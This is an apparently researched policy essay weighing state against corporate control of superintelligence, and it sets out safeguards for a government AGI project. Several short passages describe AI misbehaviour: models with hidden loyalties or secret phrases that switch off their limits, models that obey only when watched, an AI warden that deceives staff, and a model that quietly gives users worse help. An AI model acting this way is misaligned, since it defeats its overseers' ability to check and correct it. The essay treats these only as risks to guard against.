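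Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how well a model can attack power grids could help criminals, and results for the strongest American models are more sensitive than results for weaker Chinese ones. But officials could withhold the dangerous details and still publish whether a model failed its safety tests.

All this happened while the government was evaluating models that others had built. If it had built them itself, bad results would have embarrassed the officials deciding whether to publish those results. For now, people can also learn about American models from the companies, METR and the British institute, but a classified state project could exclude all of these sources.

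## Is superintelligence more dangerous in the hands of a state or a company?

Whether a government or a company would be more dangerous with superintelligence depends heavily on which government and which company. Courts, elections and a free press limit the leaders of a constitutional democracy far more than those of an autocracy. A company under effective law has to obey judges and regulators, but superintelligence might make it too powerful for any government to discipline. Both can hide their failures, governments by classifying them and companies by calling them trade secrets.

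| | Constitutional democracy | Autocracy | Firm under effective law | Firm that has outgrown the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Voters choose its leaders | Leaders claim to speak for the people, without a free vote | Has a right to trade, but none to govern | None |
| Accountability | To courts, legislators and voters, less so for secret work | To the ruler or ruling party | To courts, regulators, shareholders and customers | To its own leaders |
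| Motive | Security, public welfare, re-election | Keeping the regime in power | Profit | Whatever its leaders want |
| Physical force | Army and police, within legal limits | Army and police, with few limits | Almost none | Possibly robots, drones and cyberweapons |
| Ease of removal | Elections or impeachment | Coup, revolution or defeat in war | The board can dismiss its chief, and a court can break it up | A stronger state, if one is left |
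| Reach of harm | Foreigners in wartime, and citizens if the checks fail | Its own people, and foreigners in wartime | Customers and bystanders in many countries | Possibly everyone |

### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner's case for a state project is mainly about who would command superintelligence. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that it would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that the American armed forces could already seize power, but the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for more than two centuries. He adds that nobody thinks the country would be safer if private firms had nuclear weapons to balance the army's.

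AI companies have no institutions with a record like that. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as its rules allowed. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Aschenbrenner probably had this in mind when he wrote that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

In Forethought's note on world government, the philosopher William MacAskill makes the related argument that corporate governance was not designed to control political power, and that nobody has tested whether it can. By default, a company would train its AGI to obey either its chief executive or its governing bodies. Obedience to the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. If the AGI obeyed the governing bodies, the chief executive might still outwit the board, make a deal with the largest shareholders, or ignore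 them all once AGI had made him powerful enough. Even if everyone followed the rules, the largest shareholders would have power over people who had never chosen them. MacAskill says he holds these views weakly, and he does not claim that a government project would be better overall.

Both arguments assume a democracy. The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party, so a Chinese state project would have a clear chain of command without the restraints Aschenbrenner admires. Judged by how many people it represents, a dictator's state project is also no better than a company run by its founder. MacAskill calculates that moving from one person in charge to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten.

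Even in the United States, AI might weaken the institutions Aschenbrenner relies on, because generals cannot refuse an illegal order if machines have replaced them. The chain of command for nuclear weapons is also less reassuring than he implies, because an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project.

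### What restrains a company

A company under effective law has no army or courts. Its customers can leave for a rival firm, and the people it harms can sue it. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle their claims. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil, which had dominated the country's oil refining, into 34 companies, which no court could do to the Pentagon.

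A company's own government is also more powerful than the company, which makes the company less likely than a state project to become a world government, according to Forethought's note. A state project has no stronger power above it at home, and foreign governments would risk war by threatening it.

These restraints can be very slow. The tobacco settlement came almost half a century after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. If an intelligence explosion took a few months, a firm might become too powerful for the law to restrain before the first hearing, and from then on MacAskill's objections would apply in full. The case for leaving superintelligence with a company is therefore strongest while the state is clearly more powerful than the company, and superintelligence could end that advantage.

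A dispute over Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 shows, on a small scale, how a company could abuse its control of an AI and how public criticism can check it. Anthropic announced that Fable would give worse help to people developing rival frontier models, without telling them when it did so. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company quickly changed the policy so that Fable passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that the episode revealed a company able and willing to alter its models silently to get the policies it prefers. He is less worried about greed than about sincere people who are convinced they know what humanity needs. But Anthropic had announced the policy itself, and it gave way to public criticism. A secret state project might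 never have faced that criticism, and a company that no longer needed customers could have ignored it.

### How many people have governments killed?

The most cited figures for killings by governments come from R. J. Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii. He used the word "democide" for the murder of people by a government, including deaths from forced labour and deliberate starvation but not deaths in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments had killed 169 million people this way between 1900 and 1987. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian regimes, 29 million to other authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. Most of the democracies' victims were foreigners, such as civilians killed in bombing raids. Rummel later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million, after deciding to count the famine under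 Mao and many more deaths in European colonies.

Many historians think Rummel's numbers are too high. He collected published estimates, good and bad, and did little archival research. He then chose a figure between the lowest and the highest, so one greatly exaggerated estimate could raise the result. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder, writing in 2011 using evidence from Soviet archives, put deliberate killing of civilians under Stalin at about 6 million, or 9 million with foreseeable deaths from causes such as deportation and hunger. Tomislav Dulić examined Rummel's work on Yugoslavia in 2004 and found that he had used unreliable sources and greatly overstated the killing there. Rummel replied that Yugoslavia was a tiny part of his data.

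Rummel's comparison between types of government is more reliable than his totals. If he exaggerated every totalitarian regime's killings as much as he seems to have exaggerated Stalin's, the totalitarian figure would fall to about 29 million, still more than 14 times his figure for democracies. His work is therefore strong evidence against giving superintelligence to an autocracy, but much weaker evidence for preferring a company to a democratic government.

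### When private rulers had armies

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading firm. By 1765 it had its own army and had won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. When drought led to famine in 1769–70, the Company gave little relief and kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, its governor in Bengal, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, but that revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768. His estimate implies about 10 million deaths, though some recent historians think the number was closer to one million. The shareholders who could have changed the policy lived in London and received dividends from the taxes.

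Parliament began to supervise the East India Company in 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. Under state rule, another famine killed about 3 million people in Bengal in 1943. The government responsible for Bengal answered to British voters, but the victims could not vote in British elections, so democracy in Britain did little to protect them. People outside the United States would be in a similar position if the US government controlled superintelligence.

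King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 as his private possession, separate from the Belgian state. To make villagers gather rubber, his soldiers and the companies he licensed took women hostage, burned villages and killed people who missed their quotas. Adam Hochschild popularized an estimate that the population fell by about 10 million, but nobody had taken a census, and other estimates are as low as about one million. Disease caused much of the decline. The abuses became a scandal partly because Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships brought rubber to Belgium and went back carrying mainly guns and ammunition. Belgium annexed the territory in 1908 after years of international protest.

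In both Bengal and the Congo, a stronger state eventually removed the private ruler, which supports the argument that companies are easier to check than states. But the private ruler of Bengal had held power for 93 years by then, and that of the Congo for 23.

### Why death totals cannot settle the question

Governments have killed far more people than companies have, partly because nearly everyone has lived under a government and few have lived under a company. Deaths per person ruled are a fairer measure. The estimates below use an average world population of 2.7 billion for Rummel's period, 15 million people in the Congo, and 7.8 million in Cambodia, where the communist Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years.

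| Rulers | Estimated deaths | Deaths per 1,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|
| All governments, 1900–1987 (Rummel) | 169 million | 0.7 |
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | 1–10 million | 3–29 |
| Khmer Rouge, 1975–1979 | 1.7 million | About 60 |

By this measure, Leopold's private rule was at least four times as deadly as the average government, though less deadly than one of the worst. The comparison is rough because historians remember the Congo for how terrible it was, while Rummel's average includes many governments that killed hardly anyone. The Congo estimates also include far more deaths from disease.

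The totals also depend on definitions. Rummel counted killing in colonies such as Leopold's as killing by governments, and a company that acquires an army and collects taxes is so much like a state that a historian could count its victims as either a government's or a company's. Companies that obey the law can also cause enormous harm without intending to kill anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, though some of them were customers of state-owned firms. The totals also leave out the deaths that governments prevented, for example by eradicating smallpox.

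The historical record is also about rulers who needed human soldiers and clerks. Bengal and the Congo suggest that businessmen and kings with private companies are no gentler than officials when nobody can stop them. The record cannot show how often a modern AI company would become that hard to stop.

### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

Writing on *Schneier on Security* in August, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want nationalisation only if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' researchers would then work in national laboratories supervised by Congress, while local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge for computing as they do for water. The laboratories would take no advertising money and would aim to make AI as useful as possible rather than to replace people with AGI. A state project like this would be much less dangerous than a race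 for military superiority, but a later government that owned the laboratories could change their purpose.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without waiting for a crash or paying their owners. He calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and distrusts the companies' leaders. He also objects that a bill Anthropic has drafted would let regulators block a model only above certain thresholds, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries. His plan would be very difficult to carry out legally, because the Constitution requires compensation and the Act has limits. Ackerman also worries that the companies are becoming part of the security state. Confiscation would end their owners' power, but it could give that same security state control of the technology.

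Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, even though competition is better at discovering what works. He also sees a threat to free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is persuasive for ordinary AI products but less so for superintelligence, because a company with a decisive strategic advantage could end competition as thoroughly as a government could.

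In March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Thompson had argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that no government will tolerate a private power that could rival its army. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI really is that powerful, Thompson wrote, Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He distinguished this from the democratic argument of Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey thinks elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI because voters can remove them but not a chief executive.

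Luckey's argument works only if elected leaders obey the law. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* answers that a promise to use AI only lawfully means little from officials who ignore the law. John Gruber (2026) observed that Congress was missing from the dispute, though it could have set the limits itself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wiblin adds that people may judge a decision by its likely outcome as well as by the process behind it. Thompson partly agrees with these critics, since he too is uneasy about AI surveillance and wants new laws against it. Thompson's main argument is a good explanation of why governments will try to control superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think they would use it well.

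Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic very differently, as part of the "death rattle of the old republic", according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. But after the Fable shutdown in June, he also criticised Anthropic for expecting to stay above politics. He wrote in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, that making superintelligence is "a profoundly political act" and that a model like Mythos affects state sovereignty.

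Ball thinks voters and their representatives can judge whether it is fair for a model to secretly sabotage a user's work, but are poorly placed to judge how serious a particular way around a model's safeguards is. The officials who tried to do so in June had little time, little technical knowledge and a grudge against the company. Ball wants a law that binds both the government and the companies. When the American drug regulator rejects a medicine, for example, it has to give written reasons, and the company can appeal. Ball and Thompson both expect governments to assert control over superintelligence, but Thompson mostly wants the company to give way, while Ball would also restrain the government. Ball's answer is better as long as the government obeys such a law.

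### Whom do Americans trust?

Americans don't much trust either AI companies or the federal government with AI. In a late 2025 YouGov survey of 51,993 people for Anthropic (2026), 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government, and 43% trusted independent experts. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by September 2026, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

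Poll results on whether the government or companies should control AI vary with the question asked. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49% said the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and 15% said the companies should. But ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found in February that 53% would let companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% would make them give the military full access. Both results would make sense if many people favour whichever side wants to restrict AI.

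Trust in government also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026 that share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in October 2026. A state project would last through several elections, so people who trusted it at the start might later lose that trust.

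Fear of technology companies has grown as well. In June 2026, 52% of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the opposite, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. In a Verasight poll, 69% of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and 64% did when the question named Bernie Sanders as the sponsor. But Verasight was asking about sharing wealth, not about who should command the AI.

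*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a RAND study, came closest to asking this question. It surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 about whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose a form of control, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one, ahead of the US government or private firms alone. The survey took place before the disputes of 2026. It also did not describe how either partnership would work, so respondents may have assumed that the partners would watch each other, when they could also protect each other.

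### When state and company join

The most dangerous arrangement may be a government and a company so closely tied that neither will restrain the other. The company would supply the technology, and the government would supply force, secrecy and protection from lawsuits. Officials would lose money or military power if they punished the company, and the company would lose its best customer if it refused an order.

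Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a government's leaders want to misuse superintelligence, and an independent 10% chance that a company's leaders do. If either had sole control, the chance of misuse that year would be 10%. If they shared control and each blocked 70% of the other's attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded would be about 6%. If neither resisted the other, it would be 19%. These numbers are invented, but they show how sharing control can be riskier than having a single owner if the partners don't resist each other.

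In the Congo Free State, Leopold's administration owned half the shares of ABIR, one of the largest rubber companies, and gave it police powers over the people in its territory. Villagers could not usefully complain to the government about the company, because the government shared the profits. In Britain, the East India Company agreed in 1767 to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament eventually intervened, but the payments and shareholdings gave it a financial reason to wait.

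The government of a modern democracy can also benefit from working with companies in ways that weaken legal checks. In 2005 journalists revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants. Customers sued AT&T for helping, but Congress gave the phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, and the courts dismissed the cases. The Constitution's limits on searches apply mainly to the government, so officials can also benefit from letting a company collect the data.

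AI companies and Washington have moved closer but have not reached this point. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had privately pitched officials for months on a government stake, an idea that could lead to a very large public investment in unprofitable firms. Even a small stake would give officials a reason to want the company to succeed. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects would go much further by merging the leading companies. He hopes that Congress and allied democracies would keep it in check. Without those checks, his plan would remove both competition between companies and the government's independence from the industry.

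Close cooperation does not always have this effect. Inspectors who work inside a company may learn of dangers that outsiders would miss, and a government can buy a company's software while still prosecuting it for breaking the law. The effect depends on whether each side can still refuse the other without serious harm to itself. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because it had other customers and could go to court. In June the government could take Fable off the market without hurting its own finances. If the Treasury had owned a large share of Anthropic and the army had depended on its models, both decisions would have been much harder.

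## What would make a state project less dangerous?

The joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects would leave the United States with a single AI project and no domestic rival able to check it. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare that outcome with keeping several projects. They think it is very unclear which would be better, but they tentatively guess that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

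### One project or several?

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety for fear of being overtaken. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, and regulators could slow several companies down together. Competition can also help safety, because rivals examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

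The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling America's chips would lengthen its lead and leave more time to stop and fix problems. But a large bureaucracy with fewer competing ideas might work more slowly, and China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the model weights or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. A Chinese merger is a less serious worry because China's shortage of chips would still leave it far behind in computing power, but that shortage doesn't reduce the risk of theft.

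A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best security, but it would also be a more tempting target. Suppose spies have a 10% chance of stealing the weights from any one company. With three such companies and independent chances, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. Merging the companies would lower this risk unless spies tried so much harder to steal from the single project that their chance of success rose above 27%.

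The argument about power weighs more clearly against a merged project. Merging would remove the outside experts best able to find a hidden loyalty in the project's models. The project would not need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the White House, because a president can give more attention to one project than to each of several.

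The strongest reply is that several projects are harder to secure and to slow down than one. A pause works only if every leading developer observes it, so the least cautious company determines how fast they all move. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that being able to stop work during an intelligence explosion, even for a few months, might matter a great deal. The US government has shown that it can take one company's models off the market, but not that it can halt research at several companies at once.

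Hadshar and Davidson accept that regulation may fail to control racing and that only a merged project might be able to protect its weights. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers put it. Someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely has good reason to care more about the ability to stop.

Both think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and they suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models slightly behind its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan for a single project that seems close to robust enough. They ask what would stop the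 project's leaders from ignoring the checks once it had enormous power, and any proposed safeguard needs an answer to that.

### Rules inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could safely run a project that merged the companies, without taking a position on whether it should merge them. Staff would report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model crossed a listed threshold. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

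Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff.

A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether work could continue. Engineers would have to convince it that the next step was safe at several checkpoints:

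1. before the initial training run;
2. after that run, before further training;
3. before staff used the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
4. before the model gained access to more data, computing power or outside systems.

The project would stop unless a supermajority of the board voted to continue. The Manhattan Project's civilian committee could only advise the president, and the four physicists on its scientific panel were not full members. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board binding authority. She suggests the closest precedent may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make binding rules for reactors.

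That precedent also shows how a president might get rid of the safeguard. The law allows a president to remove a nuclear commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of these grounds. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a special inspector general to audit the project's safety work, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

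These rules would help most if the project's leaders were honest but in a hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, except to advise the government to plan for a coup attempt by people inside the project.

### Protecting staff who object

The project could also copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for staff who disagree with a safety decision. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection, and the employee can appeal. A colleague can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this to a channel that only passes complaints to leaders, who can ignore them.

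Legal protection for staff who report dangers may be too weak. The law protects contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

Leaders can ignore an internal complaint, but they cannot easily undo a disclosure to Congress or the press. Such disclosures depend on people working in the project, so this safeguard weakens as AI takes over their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a firm limit on how much AI may speed up the research, because a 30-fold speedup could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. The limit would also keep more people in a position to object.

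### Congress and the courts

Congress controls the money, and a president cannot dismiss its members. If Congress funded the project one year at a time, the project's leaders would need approval every year. This works only if legislators know what they are paying for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that the government kept much of the Manhattan Project's money in an account hidden from Congress, the cabinet and the vice-president. A superintelligent system might also earn enough to pay for itself, and Congress would then lose its main source of influence.

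Judges would need access to secret evidence to oversee a classified AI project. Since 1978, a special American court has met behind closed doors to review requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, and Congress could create a similar court for such a project. Its judges would usually hear only the government's side, unless the law provided an independent lawyer to argue against it. They would also depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems had replaced those officials, a ruling would have little effect unless the systems obeyed it.

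### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes government work should serve their users loyally but refuse to break core laws, including constitutional and criminal law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so helped their boss and was unlikely to get him into trouble. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, which earlier scholars often assumed would be necessary.

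The law would have to impose legal duties on AI agents, though it would not necessarily have to give them rights. O'Keefe and his co-authors show why with an imaginary prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. But the law that allows this suit covers only persons, so it would not apply to an AI warden. The medical staff would not be liable, because the AI had deceived them, and the state itself might be immune, in which case the prisoner would get no compensation.

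*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress should fund government AI agents only if officials first show, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The rule matters most for surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons. An agent that designs leaflets for national parks could probably be exempt. Courts could also cancel official decisions made by agents that failed the test, and the government's own agents could refuse to deal with any agent without proof that it had passed.

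The proposal has several difficulties:

- **Choosing the laws.** Making an agent obey every law would probably be impractical, and the meaning of a law is often uncertain until a court decides.
- **Judging intent.** Many crimes depend on what the offender meant to do, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawyers cannot simply apply this idea to AI.
- **Gaps in the law.** The same paper warns that actions which are harmless when people do them may be harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. Large numbers of agents might, for example, learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets.
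- **Unreliable training.** *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that nobody can reduce a trained model's behaviour to fixed rules, so developers cannot build in obedience as they would build a lock.
- **Misleading tests.** A model might follow the law only when it thinks someone is watching, or have a secret phrase that switches its limits off.
- **Presidential power.** A president may claim the authority to interpret the law for the whole executive branch. An agent that accepted his interpretation would offer little protection against him.

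More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

Even a model that followed the law perfectly would do so only until someone retrained it. The leaders of a state project would hold the weights and employ people who could change them. But retraining takes time, and a law-following model could refuse to help. A leader could not use such a system for a sudden coup, but could prepare for one over several months if nobody outside the project checked which version was running. An inspector could check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the approved version.

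### Several suppliers of military AI

A president cannot secretly retrain a model that he does not hold. This strengthens the case for Davidson's idea that several companies should supply the army's AI, audit one another's models and be able to shut down one another's robots. If each of two suppliers has an independent 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty, the chance that both have done so is 1%, and even then the two loyalties might not be to the same person.

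This protection disappears if all the companies start from the same model. In Hadshar and Davidson's compromise, where several companies adapt a central project's model, a loyalty hidden in the original could survive in every version. To be independent, suppliers would have to train their own models and control their own means of shutting the robots down. That would create a military weakness, because an enemy who disabled any one supplier's system might stop the whole force.

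The suppliers also need models nearly as good as the leader's. To keep rivals from falling too far behind, Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and perhaps to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

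A president could still openly demand obedience in every contract, but Congress could forbid such terms in advance. The president would then have to break the law or seize the companies, and either would be hard to hide.

### A coalition modelled on Intelsat

Foreign governments could restrain a president who had overcome every check at home. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers as a precedent Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone but wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed a temporary agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, only two years after Congress approved the idea.

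The agreement gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. The allies accepted American control at first in return for a promise of new negotiations. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

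Forethought's 2026 proposal applies this model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and members would ban large training runs outside it. The agreement would end five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever came first.

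| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as the principles the AI follows and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the rule about founders. Without that rule, the United States could reach two-thirds with the votes of later members and no other founder. It could even make major decisions alone if companies, whose shares would carry no votes, bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares. The United States would then hold 52 out of 77, or about 68%.

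Voting rules would not stop an American president who took over the project, so the proposal adds physical safeguards. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

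These measures depend on the hardware rather than on American goodwill. American soldiers could seize the data centres on American soil and try to disconnect the switches. A model also has to be decrypted in some form while it runs, so the chips would need to hide the weights even from people with physical access to the hardware. The switches also create a danger, since one founder could shut down the project out of anger or because hackers had broken into its systems. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce any commitment against a country that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

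Sharing a project also makes secrets harder to keep. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that preventing the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, and that this might be reason enough to reject the idea. Splitting the weights would help, because a spy in one country would get only part of them, but it would not protect the research methods that every member's scientists had learned.

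Countries outside the founding group would have good reasons to object. China could join as an ordinary member, but it would have to give up independent frontier development and accept American control of most decisions. Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would receive some profits, limited access to the AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. They could not enforce that promise against a superintelligent system. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought admits that the founders represent only a small part of humanity and that this is unjust to everyone else, but considers a small group more feasible.

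### A partnership led by the United States

Haydn Belfield's proposal, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would require less of the US government. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds with money and parts from several allied countries. The partners might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European members of NATO. They would begin with one pilot model and invest more only if it succeeded.

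The US government would consult its partners but make the decisions. The data centres would probably be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Partners could either use the model remotely or receive copies of the weights for licensed organisations in their own countries.

Belfield compares a joint project by allied governments with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks the joint project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He thinks rivals would have less fear of a surprise attack, since Washington could hardly persuade several governments to join one in secret. China might not be reassured if the alliance included Japan and Taiwan and controlled the supply of advanced chips.

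Because the allies would have no vote, their main protection would be the right to leave. Threatening to leave is serious while the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips, but the threat weakens once the country has enough chips to finish the system. An ally with its own copy of the weights would be safer, because it could keep using the model after a break with Washington. The F-35 is a discouraging precedent, because in 2009 the Pentagon said it would not give any partner the code that controls the aircraft's software. Sharing weights would also give spies more places to steal them from.

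### Which safeguards would survive a hostile leader?

Some of these safeguards last only as long as the project's leaders respect them. Others depend on something the leaders do not control, such as another country's key or another company's model.

| Safeguard | How leaders could discard it | Does it need their continued consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Board, checkpoints and inspector general | Dismiss the members or ignore them | Yes |
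| Internal channel for objections | Ignore the complaints | Yes |
| Disclosures by staff | Replace the staff with AI | No, while people do the work |
| Yearly funding from Congress | Find other income | No, until the project can pay for itself |
| Court rulings | Refuse to obey | Yes, unless officials or AI systems insist on obeying |
| Law-following AI | Retrain it | Yes, though retraining takes time |
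| Independent suppliers | Seize them or build much better AI | No, while their models stay competitive |
| Split weights and shared switches | Seize the data centres and defeat the hardware | No, if the hardware holds |
| Allies' right to leave | Stockpile chips first | No, while the project needs their supplies |

Every "no" in the table depends on a condition, and most of these conditions become harder to meet as the project's AI improves. Leaders who held the strongest system would also have little reason to share control of it. Governments would therefore need to put the strongest safeguards in place early, while nobody knows who will lead and each side has something to gain from limits on the others.

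The weaker safeguards can still give a warning. A president who dismissed the safety board would reveal something about his intentions, and a treaty could attach a consequence to that. For example, it could require the other founders to withhold their parts of the weights whenever the board had too few members to vote. The president could still dismiss the board, but he would then be unable to decrypt the model.
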